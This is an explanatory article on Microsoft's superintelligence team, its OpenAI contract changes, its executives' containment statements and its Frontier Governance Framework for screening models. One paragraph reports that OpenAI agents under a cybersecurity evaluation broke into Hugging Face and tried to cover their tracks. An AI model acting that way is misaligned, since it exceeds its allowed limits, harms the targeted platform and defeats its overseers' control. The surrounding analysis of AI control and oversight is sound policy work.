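# Microsoft's pursuit of superintelligence and its public doctrine of containment

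## Microsoft's path to its own superintelligence team

Microsoft has invested in advanced artificial intelligence since 2019, when it first put money into OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. For the next six years, Microsoft mostly sold OpenAI's models and trained only smaller ones of its own. On 6 November 2025, it announced a team to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI that goes far beyond human performance. The executive in charge, Mustafa Suleyman, had warned for years that people must contain such technology. He called the team's goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays subordinate to people, has limited autonomy and works mostly in specific domains.

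Critics think Microsoft's warning about superintelligence conflicts with its goal of building it. Defenders think a careful company of Microsoft's size should be at the forefront. Both sides use a few terms whose meanings ordinary speech tends to blur.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across most tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds it. Journalists do not always distinguish the two. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* used both words broadly for systems that equal or surpass human intelligence across many disciplines. In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote that AGI would be about as capable as an individual person at most cognitive tasks, while a superintelligence might be wiser than all of humanity combined. They added that no such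 system existed and that the label was, for now, "better marketing than science".

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. That level keeps rising, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep training stronger models.

Microsoft uses "containment" to mean securing and controlling an AI system so that it cannot act beyond set limits. Alignment means making the system's aims and behaviour fit what people intend, so that it does not aim to harm them. For example, engineers can contain a system by withholding passwords and network access, and can try to align it by training it not to misuse them if it had them.

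Limits can also apply at different points in a model's life. A company limits a deployed system when, for example, it requires its AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human action between steps) to ask before paying a bill. It limits development if it refuses to train a more capable model until it has passed certain tests, or agrees to train it more slowly. A company can restrict everything its finished models do and still build stronger ones as fast as its chips allow, so a promise of "containment" means little until one knows which limits it covers.

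### Suleyman and Microsoft AI

Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought it in 2014, and *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) traces much of today's AI race to that purchase. Suleyman later started Inflection, a chatbot company, and in 2023 published *The Coming Wave* with Michael Bhaskar. In it he argues that AI and synthetic biology will become cheap and spread widely, as nearly every powerful technology before them has, and that this could give many people the means to cause a catastrophe. He calls for containment through technical safeguards, audits, control of scarce supplies such as chips, and treaties, but concedes that history gives little reason to expect it to succeed. Containment in the book is broader than in Microsoft's current usage because it includes slowing AI development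 by limiting access to chips, as well as restricting finished systems.

Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 as chief executive of a new organisation, Microsoft AI (Microsoft, 2024). Karén Simonyan, who came with him from Inflection, became its chief scientist, and several other Inflection researchers moved in the same deal. Suleyman's job mainly involved consumer products, especially Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff that past success protects nobody in the software industry and that the company needed the capacity to innovate. But Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI limited what Suleyman's division could try to build.

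### The old contract with OpenAI

Microsoft had put an initial $1 billion into that partnership and more than $12 billion in later rounds, according to GeekWire, which drew on court filings. Microsoft (2025) said that in return, as of January 2025, it could use OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), covering models and infrastructure, in products like Copilot. It also shared revenue with OpenAI, and OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, ran exclusively on Azure. These arrangements were to run until 2030.

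According to Goldman and Kahn, the deal barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself and capped the size of the models it could train. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them.

A cap like this limits the total number of multiplications and additions, known as floating-point operations, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that this total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Once a developer reaches the cap, it can make the model bigger only by training it on less text, and vice versa. The cap applies whether or not anyone thinks the model is AGI, which makes it much easier to enforce than a ban on "pursuing AGI". Goldman and Kahn gave no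 figure for Microsoft's cap. They described its unit as calculations per second, but that measures a computer's speed, and a cap on a whole training run has to count total calculations.

Accounts of the ban differ somewhat. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* cites The Information for the 2030 end date. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) says that Microsoft agreed not to pursue AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban, under which Microsoft could not use OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. The broader reading fits better with Suleyman's complaint, and with the fact that the two companies later thought it necessary to announce that Microsoft could pursue AGI independently. Either way, Microsoft faced a real limit on development,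 which came from a business deal and not a safety policy.

Microsoft's second problem was the so-called AGI clause. TechRepublic explains that OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived. Microsoft, which could not build AGI itself, could then keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. The same could happen if the technology reached a set level of profit. The Decoder relayed a report that Microsoft was holding up OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit arm, over which it had a veto, to get the clause removed.

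### What the October 2025 agreement changed

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a non-binding memorandum on 11 September 2025, giving no terms beyond a promise to finish the contract (OpenAI, 2025). The definitive agreement followed on 28 October. Its most important provision for the history of the superintelligence team allows Microsoft to "independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", according to the joint announcement (OpenAI, 2025).

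A narrower compute limit survived. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone has declared AGI, its models must stay within compute thresholds. The companies did not publish the thresholds, saying only that they were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time. As the announcement is worded, the thresholds do not apply to models built without OpenAI's IP. This gives Microsoft a contractual reason to train models from scratch, in addition to any wish for independence.

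Microsoft backed OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. After the conversion, Microsoft held a stake worth about $135 billion, or roughly 27 percent of the company, counting all rights to shares as already converted. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, its share would have been 32.5 percent.

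Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and would include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems, would end in 2030, or earlier if AGI arrived first. OpenAI counted models intended only for research or internal use as research. Microsoft kept its rights to model architecture, weights (a trained model's parameters) and the code for running and fine-tuning models, which did not count as research. The deal did not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware.

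The AGI clause remained but lost much of its force. OpenAI could still declare AGI, though an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. Verification would end revenue sharing and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, but Microsoft would keep its access to the models.

OpenAI also became free to develop some products with other companies, release certain models with open weights (so that anyone can download and run them) and sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud. It contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, which Microsoft must have the data centres to supply. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business.

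Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that the outcome was a "best-of-both environment" in which Microsoft could pursue its own superintelligence and keep working with OpenAI.

### The amendments of 2026

These terms lasted about six months. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that nothing between them had changed. Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and the contract kept the same definition of AGI and the same procedure for deciding whether it had been achieved.

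Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract on 27 April. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products still appear there first unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what they need. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes a trade in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity and stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

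Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the February and April statements, took that last phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, "as far as I can tell". He must be right about the revenue share, since the payments no longer depend on whether anyone verifies AGI. The rest is less certain. In the April announcement, the companies did not mention the expert panel, the research rights that AGI would cut short, or the compute thresholds. They also did not withdraw Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI. They described Microsoft as a major shareholder without giving a percentage, so the 27 percent figure is reliable only for October 2025, before OpenAI's later fundraising.

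### The founding of the team

Suleyman announced the Microsoft AI (MAI) Superintelligence Team nine days after the October deal. In *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, Suleyman (2025) defined humanist superintelligence as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity", so the mission included both containment and alignment from the start. A longer essay under his name came out at the same time. GeekWire highlighted medical diagnosis and clean energy as its early directions. In clean energy, AI might speed up work on materials, batteries and fusion.

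The team built more on existing work and staff than the announcement suggested. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that his division had been working towards "self-sufficiency" in AI for about a year, starting well before the contract allowed it to seek AGI. Simonyan and other senior researchers shifted their attention to the new goal, joining people Microsoft had already hired from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft did not disclose how large the team would become. Suleyman told Axios that it would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models.

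He told Albergotti that Microsoft would give up some capability, if necessary, to keep people in control. Albergotti accepted the concern as genuine but noted that it suits Microsoft's business. Companies that buy Office and Windows would be happy with average intelligence that almost never fails and do not ask for superintelligence. Unpredictable models have slowed their adoption of AI. If that is right, Microsoft would do some of what it does in the name of control anyway, to please customers. Its behavior when control reduces sales or slows its work is a harder test of the doctrine.

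### Who leads the work now

Suleyman ran both the superintelligence team and Copilot until March 2026, when Microsoft separated the two jobs. In the two memos published as *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman told employees that Suleyman would concentrate on superintelligence and Microsoft's models, while Jacob Andreou, formerly of Snap, would take over the Copilot experience for consumers and businesses. Suleyman wrote that he had come to Microsoft with "an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence", though the OpenAI contract ruled that out when he arrived in 2024. The memos also include more ordinary aims, such as tuning models for business customers and lowering the cost of running AI in Microsoft's products.

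A week later Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, who had led the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. He joined the team that Suleyman then led, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) shows that by late August Farhadi headed the team as a corporate vice president. Suleyman remains above the team as chief executive of Microsoft AI, and in September Herrera's *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) still described him as leading the company's model development.

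Farhadi talks about the work quite differently from Suleyman. He told GeekWire that companies would compete on cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment at scale, more than on bigger models with better benchmark scores. Asked about AGI, he said, "I don't understand what that means." His comments lend some support to the suspicion that "superintelligence" is partly a brand. Still, under the March memos, the same team is to build frontier models at scale, and the capability of those models doesn't depend on whether the team uses the term AGI.

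Copilot now has two leaders who report to Nadella. According to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, as of 1 October Andreou is executive vice president for Copilot and Charles Lamanna is executive vice president for Copilot, Agents and Platform, with the heads of Office and Teams now under him. Andreou also reports secondarily to Suleyman. The people who build Microsoft's models therefore work in a different part of the company from those who decide what agents may do inside its products, though Suleyman, Andreou and Lamanna all belonged to the joint Copilot leadership group that Nadella set up in March.

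### The critique and the reply

Critics say that Microsoft's conduct contradicts its warnings. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026) contrasts Suleyman's statement that AI improving AI is a dangerous capability with Microsoft's race to the frontier and the agents it is bringing to Windows 11. A year earlier, Suleyman had told Axios that Microsoft was itself pursuing recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI, and that "we are accelerationists". In the critics' view, Microsoft's containment restricts what finished models may do but leaves the company free to build stronger ones as fast as it can.

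Microsoft's defenders answer that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese institutions have similar ambitions, so frontier AI will advance with or without Microsoft, and that a safety-minded company should not leave the lead to less careful ones. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that developers should go "as fast as possible within the constraints of making sure it doesn't harm us". In September 2026 he also told Herrera that the leading laboratories should coordinate on safety and disclose to responsible third parties how capable their models are.

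## What Microsoft's leaders say about containment and racing

Whether Microsoft's conduct contradicts its leaders' promise depends on how they worded it. Suleyman gave the longest version in the essay he published on 6 November 2025, the day he announced the superintelligence team. He and Nadella have restated it many times since, in posts, memos and interviews. Some versions would stop Microsoft from building a dangerous model, while others would only stop it from releasing one.

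### The November 2025 essay

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) credits human intelligence and invention with raising life expectancy from 30 to 75 in 250 years, and expects AI to carry that progress further. He then describes the industry as heading toward a system with an open-ended ability of "learning to learn", which would probably keep improving until it far exceeded people at every activity.

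Developers intend superintelligence to keep getting smarter than the people who have to control it. Because it keeps changing, they would have to keep containing and aligning it "in perpetuity". Every other laboratory, start-up and government would have to succeed as well, since one company's care does not protect people from another's carelessness. Suleyman writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how to guarantee safety, and he invites anyone who disagrees to correct him.

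Suleyman writes that superintelligence needs "provable, robust containment and alignment alongside it", and that until the answer exists, people need to understand all the avenues, including those that lead away from superintelligence. He stops short of saying that nobody should build it until then. "Alongside" is a much weaker rule than "before", because it allows a company to train the model and look for ways to control it at the same time. Elsewhere he insists that the order is key and that his approach means "proactively avoiding harm and then accelerating", which sounds more like "before". The essay supports both readings, and much of the later argument depends on which one Microsoft meant.

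He proposes instead to build humanist superintelligence as a series of systems for particular domains, which he expects to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". His example is MAI-DxO, a medical system that solved 85 percent of the diagnostic case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He writes that human doctors solve about 20 percent at best.

Suleyman's claim that narrow systems are easier to contain has some merit. A system that only reads test results and proposes diagnoses doesn't need bank passwords or permission to run its own code, and testers can concentrate on that one kind of work. But he doesn't show that a system can go far beyond human doctors and stay narrow. He also calls MAI-DxO an "orchestrator", meaning software that directs other models through a task. In such a design, the surrounding software may impose the limits, while the underlying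 model can do many other things. Only their technical record can show whether Microsoft's own models are domain-specific.

His confidence varies between passages. At one point he describes humanist superintelligence as AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box" and says it will serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". Near the end, he merely hopes that limits on domain and autonomy "can avoid some of the risks". Only the later claim fits his earlier concession that nobody knows how to guarantee control over a very capable system. Without that knowledge, he can't be sure that any particular system of this kind is unable to escape control.

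Suleyman rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" and prefers to see the work as part of a long human effort to improve life. A few pages later he describes "immense competitive pressure" and a collective action problem, in which each party does what suits it best and everyone ends up worse off. Developers of less safe systems may be able to build faster and let them operate more freely, so a careful developer risks falling behind. This describes a race, and Suleyman probably accepts that Microsoft is in one but refuses to treat it as a reason for building superintelligence, which is a consistent position. If so, his refusal is little guide to how Microsoft will behave, because the company faces the same pressure whatever its executives think of the metaphor.

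Suleyman wants companies and governments to coordinate, starting with openness about what each of them is trying to build, but he commits Microsoft to nothing specific if the others refuse. He also asks who should judge whether developers are about to lose control, and does not answer. The essay closes with a recruitment pitch for a "lean, fast-moving lab" with a new cluster of GB200 chips already running. In a shorter version for the opinion service Project Syndicate, Suleyman (2025) wrote that Microsoft does not want superintelligence "at any cost" and will follow "a careful path" towards a contained superintelligence.

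### From "anti-goal" to "stop entirely"

In an interview the same month, Suleyman called superintelligence an "anti-goal", something developers should steer away from. He leads a superintelligence team himself, but he distinguishes two meanings of the word, which he explained in a December interview with Bloomberg (2025). He said the industry uses it to mean a system that can learn any new task and do better than all humans combined at everything. He prefers a version that stays aligned to human interests.

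He then made the firmest promise in any of these statements, that Microsoft "won't continue to develop" any system that might escape its control unless it can first prove the system safe. A few questions later, the interviewer asked whether this meant he would not release a superintelligence tool until he was confident that people could control it. "Yeah, I think that's right," he answered, and called containment and alignment "red lines". This second promise was about release rather than development. He may well have meant both, but a company that keeps only the second can still build the dangerous system and run it in its own data centres.

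In the same interview, he named three capabilities that raise the risk: setting one's own goals, improving one's own code and acting autonomously. He saw no sign yet of systems improving themselves or operating autonomously, but expected such capabilities within five or perhaps ten years. He said companies should declare how close they are to them. But a month earlier, he had told Axios that Microsoft was itself pursuing AI that improves AI. A company can pursue a capability and still approach it cautiously, but he made Microsoft's plans sound much more reassuring in the December interview than in the November one.

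In a post on X quoted in LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Warns Industry Against Rushing AI Development* (11 January 2026), Suleyman argued that containment has to come before alignment. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote, and without containment, alignment is "the equivalent of asking nicely". The reasoning is that an aligned system behaves well because of the aims its training gave it, so if the training went wrong, only outside limits can stop it. Suleyman's own essay makes it hard for him to dismiss the objection that people may be unable to contain a much more intelligent system, in which case a great deal would depend on its aims.

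In February, Mustafa Suleyman told the *Financial Times* that people should bring into the world only a superintelligence they are sure they can control. "Bring into the world" could mean either build or release. *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), a summary of that interview, describes medical superintelligence as his team's main focus.

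He sounded rather different in June, after Microsoft had shown seven new models at its developer conference. In Decoder's *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, an interview for The Verge's podcast, he said he was relieved to be "in the game and pursuing the absolute frontier". He said superintelligence was "just around the corner" and would be "basically the most valuable technology of all time", so Microsoft could not depend on another company for it indefinitely. He expected large gains from the next few orders of magnitude of computing power. A company with no containment doctrine could make the same argument about competition and supply. According to The Verge's *Mustafa Suleyman, CEO of Microsoft AI, said it's "really, really dangerous*, he also said in the episode that he wanted AIs to be "controllable, contained, accountable, aligned tools".

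In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. *Microsoft AI CEO Agrees* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Suleyman called it "a warning shot". According to METR, the independent evaluator that investigated, OpenAI was putting the agents through a cybersecurity evaluation and had supposedly isolated them. A rule against releasing uncontrolled systems, but not against building them, would not have prevented the break-in.

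On the July earnings call, Nadella told investors that customers should keep the "harness", the software that holds an AI system's memory and context, separate from the model so that they can replace any model that goes wrong. This is sensible containment, and also a reason to buy Microsoft's Foundry platform, which offers more than 11,000 models.

Nadella went further on 13 September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress at the frontier. He wrote on X that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it is helping humanity and under human control, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right, and outside evaluators embedded in the laboratories. In the same post, he said he wanted to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI" through an ecosystem where both closed and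 open-source models thrive, according to IANS's *AI not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity* (2026). Broad access may well prevent a few companies from holding too much power, but it also makes containment harder, because a developer cannot recall a model that anyone could download.

An internal memo the next day made "pacing" a little clearer. 凤凰网's *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告：AI必须处于人类控制之下* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, says Nadella compared pacing to the research and testing a company does before a launch. He told staff that as the risks rise, people should take as much time as they need, because otherwise they will lose their licence to operate anyway. On this account, Nadella mostly means deciding when to release a model. He also gives a commercial reason for patience, which makes the promise more believable if customers and governments would punish haste.

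Microsoft published its draft Code of Conduct for its models that day. Suleyman followed with a personal essay warning that Anthropic's practice of treating AI like an ethical human could produce technology nobody can control, according to Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026). In an October essay, Nadella treats advanced models as insider risks and relies on outside controls and human oversight to limit deployed systems, Free Press Journal's *Trust The Model The Least* reports.

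The latest statement, and one of the bluntest, came from Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who told Axios on 30 November 2026, "If we can't align it, we should not build it." In that case, he said, "we should stop entirely". *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (The News International, 2026) gives the date. *Microsoft AI Leader Says If AI Can't Be Controlled, It Shouldn't Be Built* (Slupski, 2026) contrasts his position with that of Amodei, who considers stopping or pausing AI "infeasible" and wants to slow down enough to steer safely. On paper, Suleyman accepts a stricter rule than Amodei, who heads a laboratory that built its reputation on safety.

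The table sorts the main statements by what they limit, and gives an event that would show that Microsoft had broken each one.

| Statement | What it limits | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, November 2025: "real restrictions on autonomy" | Deployed systems | Microsoft gives a highly capable system broad freedom to act without human approval |
| Suleyman, November 2025: superintelligence as an "anti-goal" | Development | Microsoft sets out to build an unbounded, autonomous superintelligence |
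| Suleyman, December 2025: no further development without proof of safety | Development | Microsoft keeps training a system that could escape control, with no proof that it will stay safe |
| Suleyman, December 2025: no release without confidence in control | Deployed systems | Microsoft releases a superintelligence whose control its own testers doubt |
| Suleyman, January 2026: containment before alignment | Neither, as worded: it ranks the industry's priorities | Nothing, until Microsoft defines adequate containment |
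| Suleyman, June 2026: "pursuing the absolute frontier" | Neither | Nothing: it is an ambition |
| Nadella, 13 September 2026: uncontrolled AI is "not worth pursuing" | Development | Microsoft continues a project after finding that people cannot control the result |
| Nadella, 14 September 2026: take as much time as needed | Mainly deployed systems | Microsoft launches a model on schedule with important safety tests unfinished |
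| Suleyman, 30 November 2026: do not build what "we can't align" | Development | Microsoft goes on building a model after failing to align it |

Outsiders could observe some of the breaches that concern deployed systems. Nearly all of those that concern development would happen inside the company.

### Is there a contradiction?

The claims that superintelligence needs containment and that Microsoft is building it can both be true, just as an engineer can design reactors and insist that they need containment buildings. If Microsoft's doctrine covers only what finished models may do, the charge of contradiction fails. Building superintelligence might still be reckless, but critics would have to argue that separately.

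The charge is much stronger if the doctrine limits development. Suleyman wrote in November 2025 that nobody had a reassuring answer on containment, and in January 2026 that containment has to come first. If "first" means before building, nobody should be building superintelligence yet. His December promise would also require Microsoft to stop work on any system that might run away until it had a proof that, by his own account, no one could supply.

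Microsoft can avoid this conclusion for now if none of the models it has trained has "the potential to run away", because the December rule applies only to systems that do. A drug company may similarly spend years developing a medicine that it would refuse to sell if the trials went badly. But a drug does nothing until someone takes it, whereas the Hugging Face agents did their damage during a test. A rule of this kind therefore needs a threshold that the company applies before and during training. Suleyman and Nadella did not set one in these statements, so any threshold has to come from Microsoft's written rules, chiefly its Frontier Governance Framework.

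Suleyman's forecasts also suggest the moment of decision is getting closer. In December 2025, he put the dangerous capabilities five or ten years away. By June 2026, he was saying superintelligence was around the corner, and in September, according to 凤凰网, he wrote that long-held theoretical worries had become very real. If he believes this, the December rule should soon start to constrain his own team.

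The promise has also changed subtly. In December 2025, a lack of proof was enough to stop development. In November 2026, the condition for stopping was that "we can't align it". If that means "we do not yet know how to align it", the two rules are about equally strict. If it means that developers have tried and failed, they may continue while they are unsure, as developers of new technology nearly always are. Suleyman was speaking in an interview and probably did not weigh each word, but whether Microsoft had to stop would depend on which meaning applied.

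### Whether "humanist" superintelligence is something else

Suleyman also replies that the system he is building is different from the runaway system he warns about. He says the runaway system is unbounded and highly autonomous, while his is limited in both domain and autonomy. On that view, a rule against developing a runaway system does not apply to Microsoft's project, and the "anti-goal" remark is no longer odd.

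This is Microsoft's best answer, and it works for a medical system that only diagnoses. It is less convincing for an AI companion for everyone, which Suleyman's essay lists first among its applications, ahead of medicine and clean energy. The companion would help people "learn, act, be productive and feel supported", and adapt lessons to every student. It is hard to think of a less domain-specific product, since people will bring it their homework, debts, symptoms and quarrels. Suleyman told Bloomberg that he has ten-minute conversations with Copilot on the drive home. Asked whether it was a friend, therapist or family member, he said it was "a little bit of everything".

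A companion can be broad without being superintelligent, so Microsoft could offer everyone a competent generalist and reserve superhuman ability for medicine and materials science. But Suleyman told Bloomberg that his division could now work on techniques with "the potential to exceed human performance at all tasks". In the essay, he had contrasted his project with systems "designed to beat all humans at all tasks". A technique with that potential is not yet a generally superior system, but the similar wording is hard to explain if the aim is a set of narrow specialists.

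If the domains are this wide, humanist superintelligence differs from the ordinary kind mainly in its restrictions on autonomy, which are mostly limits on deployed systems. The reply therefore clears Microsoft of contradiction but weakens the doctrine. The company may build a system as capable as anyone else's, provided it keeps that system under tight control, and Suleyman says nobody knows whether people can control something far smarter than they are.

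A critic who reposted the essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, on the forum LessWrong dislikes the short lead as well. The critic finds it horrible to make a "subordinate" companion with no goals of its own, especially one much smarter than its user, and adds that Microsoft has no idea how to stop such a system from going rogue. The moral objection depends on whether AI systems have interests that count, and Microsoft denies that they do. The second objection is close to what Suleyman concedes about containment.

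### What public statements cannot establish

Speeches and interviews are good evidence of what Microsoft wants customers, regulators and recruits to believe, and they give outsiders a standard to quote back at the company. But they are poor evidence of what Microsoft would do if meeting that standard became expensive. If Suleyman cancelled a training run because his team could not prove it safe, or let a doubtful run go ahead, the public might never hear of it. What an executive says in an interview also doesn't bind his colleagues, so Farhadi, who now heads the superintelligence team, could drop Suleyman's December promise without breaking any commitment of his own.

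The word "we" is also vague. In June, Suleyman told Decoder that OpenAI's models were "powering the majority of what we do". Microsoft sells those models and owns a large share of OpenAI, but a promise about what Microsoft will develop doesn't cover how OpenAI trains them.

In November 2026, Amodei complained that some AI chief executives repeat slogans such as "human control" for commercial and political advantage (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He competes with those executives and was answering criticism of Anthropic, so he had his own reasons to say this. Suleyman nonetheless sided with him against the slogans.

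An earlier case suggests how a breach might come to light. Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers to use its cloud for mass surveillance. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had no evidence that the Israeli government had broken these terms. In August, *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military might be using Microsoft's services for mass surveillance, and in September Microsoft disabled some of those services. Suleyman told Bloomberg that the company had acted as soon as it became aware, and that the most it can do is audit such systems and remove violators quickly. The case involved misuse by a customer rather than an AI system escaping control, but it was exposed by outside reporters, who would find it much harder to see a training run inside Microsoft's own data centres.

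## What Microsoft's written rules require of its models

Suleyman's promise includes no test result at which work on a model has to stop, but two documents Microsoft has published might supply one. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, last revised in February 2026, sets out how the company tests its most capable models and decides whether to release them. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, describes how the company's own models should behave. Microsoft applies the framework now but does not yet use the Code in training.

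### Which models Microsoft screens

In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other AI laboratories made voluntary promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with the support of governments from around the world. The framework grew out of those promises, and Microsoft issued the first version in February 2025.

Under the current version, Microsoft screens every model that counts as a frontier model under the laws that apply to it, citing as examples the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Such laws rely largely on training compute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, while California's threshold is 10²⁶. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 200 billion parameters trained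 on 20 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but below California's.

Microsoft also screens models that it has substantially fine-tuned, including models that other companies built. Fine-tuning counts as substantial if it uses more than a third as much compute as the base model. When Microsoft does not know how much compute another developer used, it sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Few adaptations come near that amount, and tuning a large model to draft contracts would normally use a tiny fraction of it.

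OpenAI's models therefore seem to fall outside the screening when Microsoft sells them largely unmodified, even though Suleyman said in June 2026 that they powered most of what Microsoft did. Like Microsoft's own less capable models, they still go through the company's general responsible-AI programme. That programme includes a central check before release, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

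### The five tracked capabilities

Microsoft looks for five capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. These include helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and helping them carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks. They also include harmful manipulation, which means distorting people's beliefs or behaviour strategically and at scale, and advanced autonomy, which means independently completing expert-level tasks, including AI research.

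Microsoft defines loss of control, the capability closest to Suleyman's warnings, as a model's ability to undermine human control by adaptive, deceptive or self-reinforcing means. The definition applies when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model "when deployed". Read literally, that phrase excludes an agent that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, though Microsoft probably didn't intend this gap.

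### From early screening to a risk level

Testing a model thoroughly for all five capabilities takes a lot of work, so Microsoft starts with a cheaper screen. It runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, for six general abilities:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
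- advanced software engineering

Microsoft assumes that dangerous skills depend on these ordinary ones. A model that is poor at scientific reasoning, for example, is unlikely to help anyone design a new pathogen. Microsoft uses a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70 percent, since a test that every leading model passes cannot reveal a jump in ability. The benchmark must also have enough questions to average out the randomness in a model's answers.

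Microsoft runs the screen during pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and again when that phase ends. It runs the screen again after post-training, which turns the model into a usable assistant or agent, and before deployment. It also repeats the screen at least every six months, because better tools and further tuning can make an existing model more capable.

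The framework covers training as well as release. Microsoft can halt a run if checks during training show a sharp rise in a model's abilities, and says it timed the checks partly to allow this. It is less certain how much an early check would catch, because models acquire much of their skill at long tasks in post-training. A test halfway through pre-training may therefore miss the autonomy that matters.

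Any model that shows "frontier capabilities" in screening gets a deeper assessment. Testers attack it, measure what it can do and record their assumptions and any doubts about their methods. They also try to draw out its full ability by fine-tuning it, giving it better tools or having several copies work together. Microsoft wants this effort to match the resources a real attacker could have. Without this step, a model might look safe only because the tests missed some of its abilities.

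Microsoft also brings in outside experts. Some run their own tests through an API, while others only review Microsoft's tests. Internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to involve outside ones.

The assessors may also consider what the model adds to the tools and information people already have, including open-weight models. This makes sense for weapons, because withholding instructions that people can already get from a free model would add little safety. But a competitor's careless release can then lower the risk rating of Microsoft's next model. If every developer reasoned this way, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

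At the end, the model receives a rating of low, medium, high or critical for each capability, before any safeguards.

### What the levels mean

Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium under its ordinary responsible-AI rules. A high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards, and these must bring the risk down to medium or lower before release. The thresholds for autonomy are the most concrete:

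| Level | What the model can do on its own |
|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software work that would take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | More complex tasks, including software work worth a few hours of human labour, though a person must step in when errors become complex or conditions change |
| High | A range of general tasks worth several days of human labour, correcting complex errors as it goes; or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
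| Critical | The entire process of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour, with a major acceleration of the field |

Even these leave room for dispute. A model that can reliably finish one day's work, but not several, falls between medium and high. Any company selling coding agents would also like its product to reach roughly the high level, so Microsoft can't put off thinking about that level as a remote possibility.

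The critical level amounts to AI improving AI, which Suleyman has called a danger and has also said Microsoft is pursuing. Microsoft does not rule out building or releasing such a model. The threshold table requires further review and mitigations for release at the critical level, the same as at the high level.

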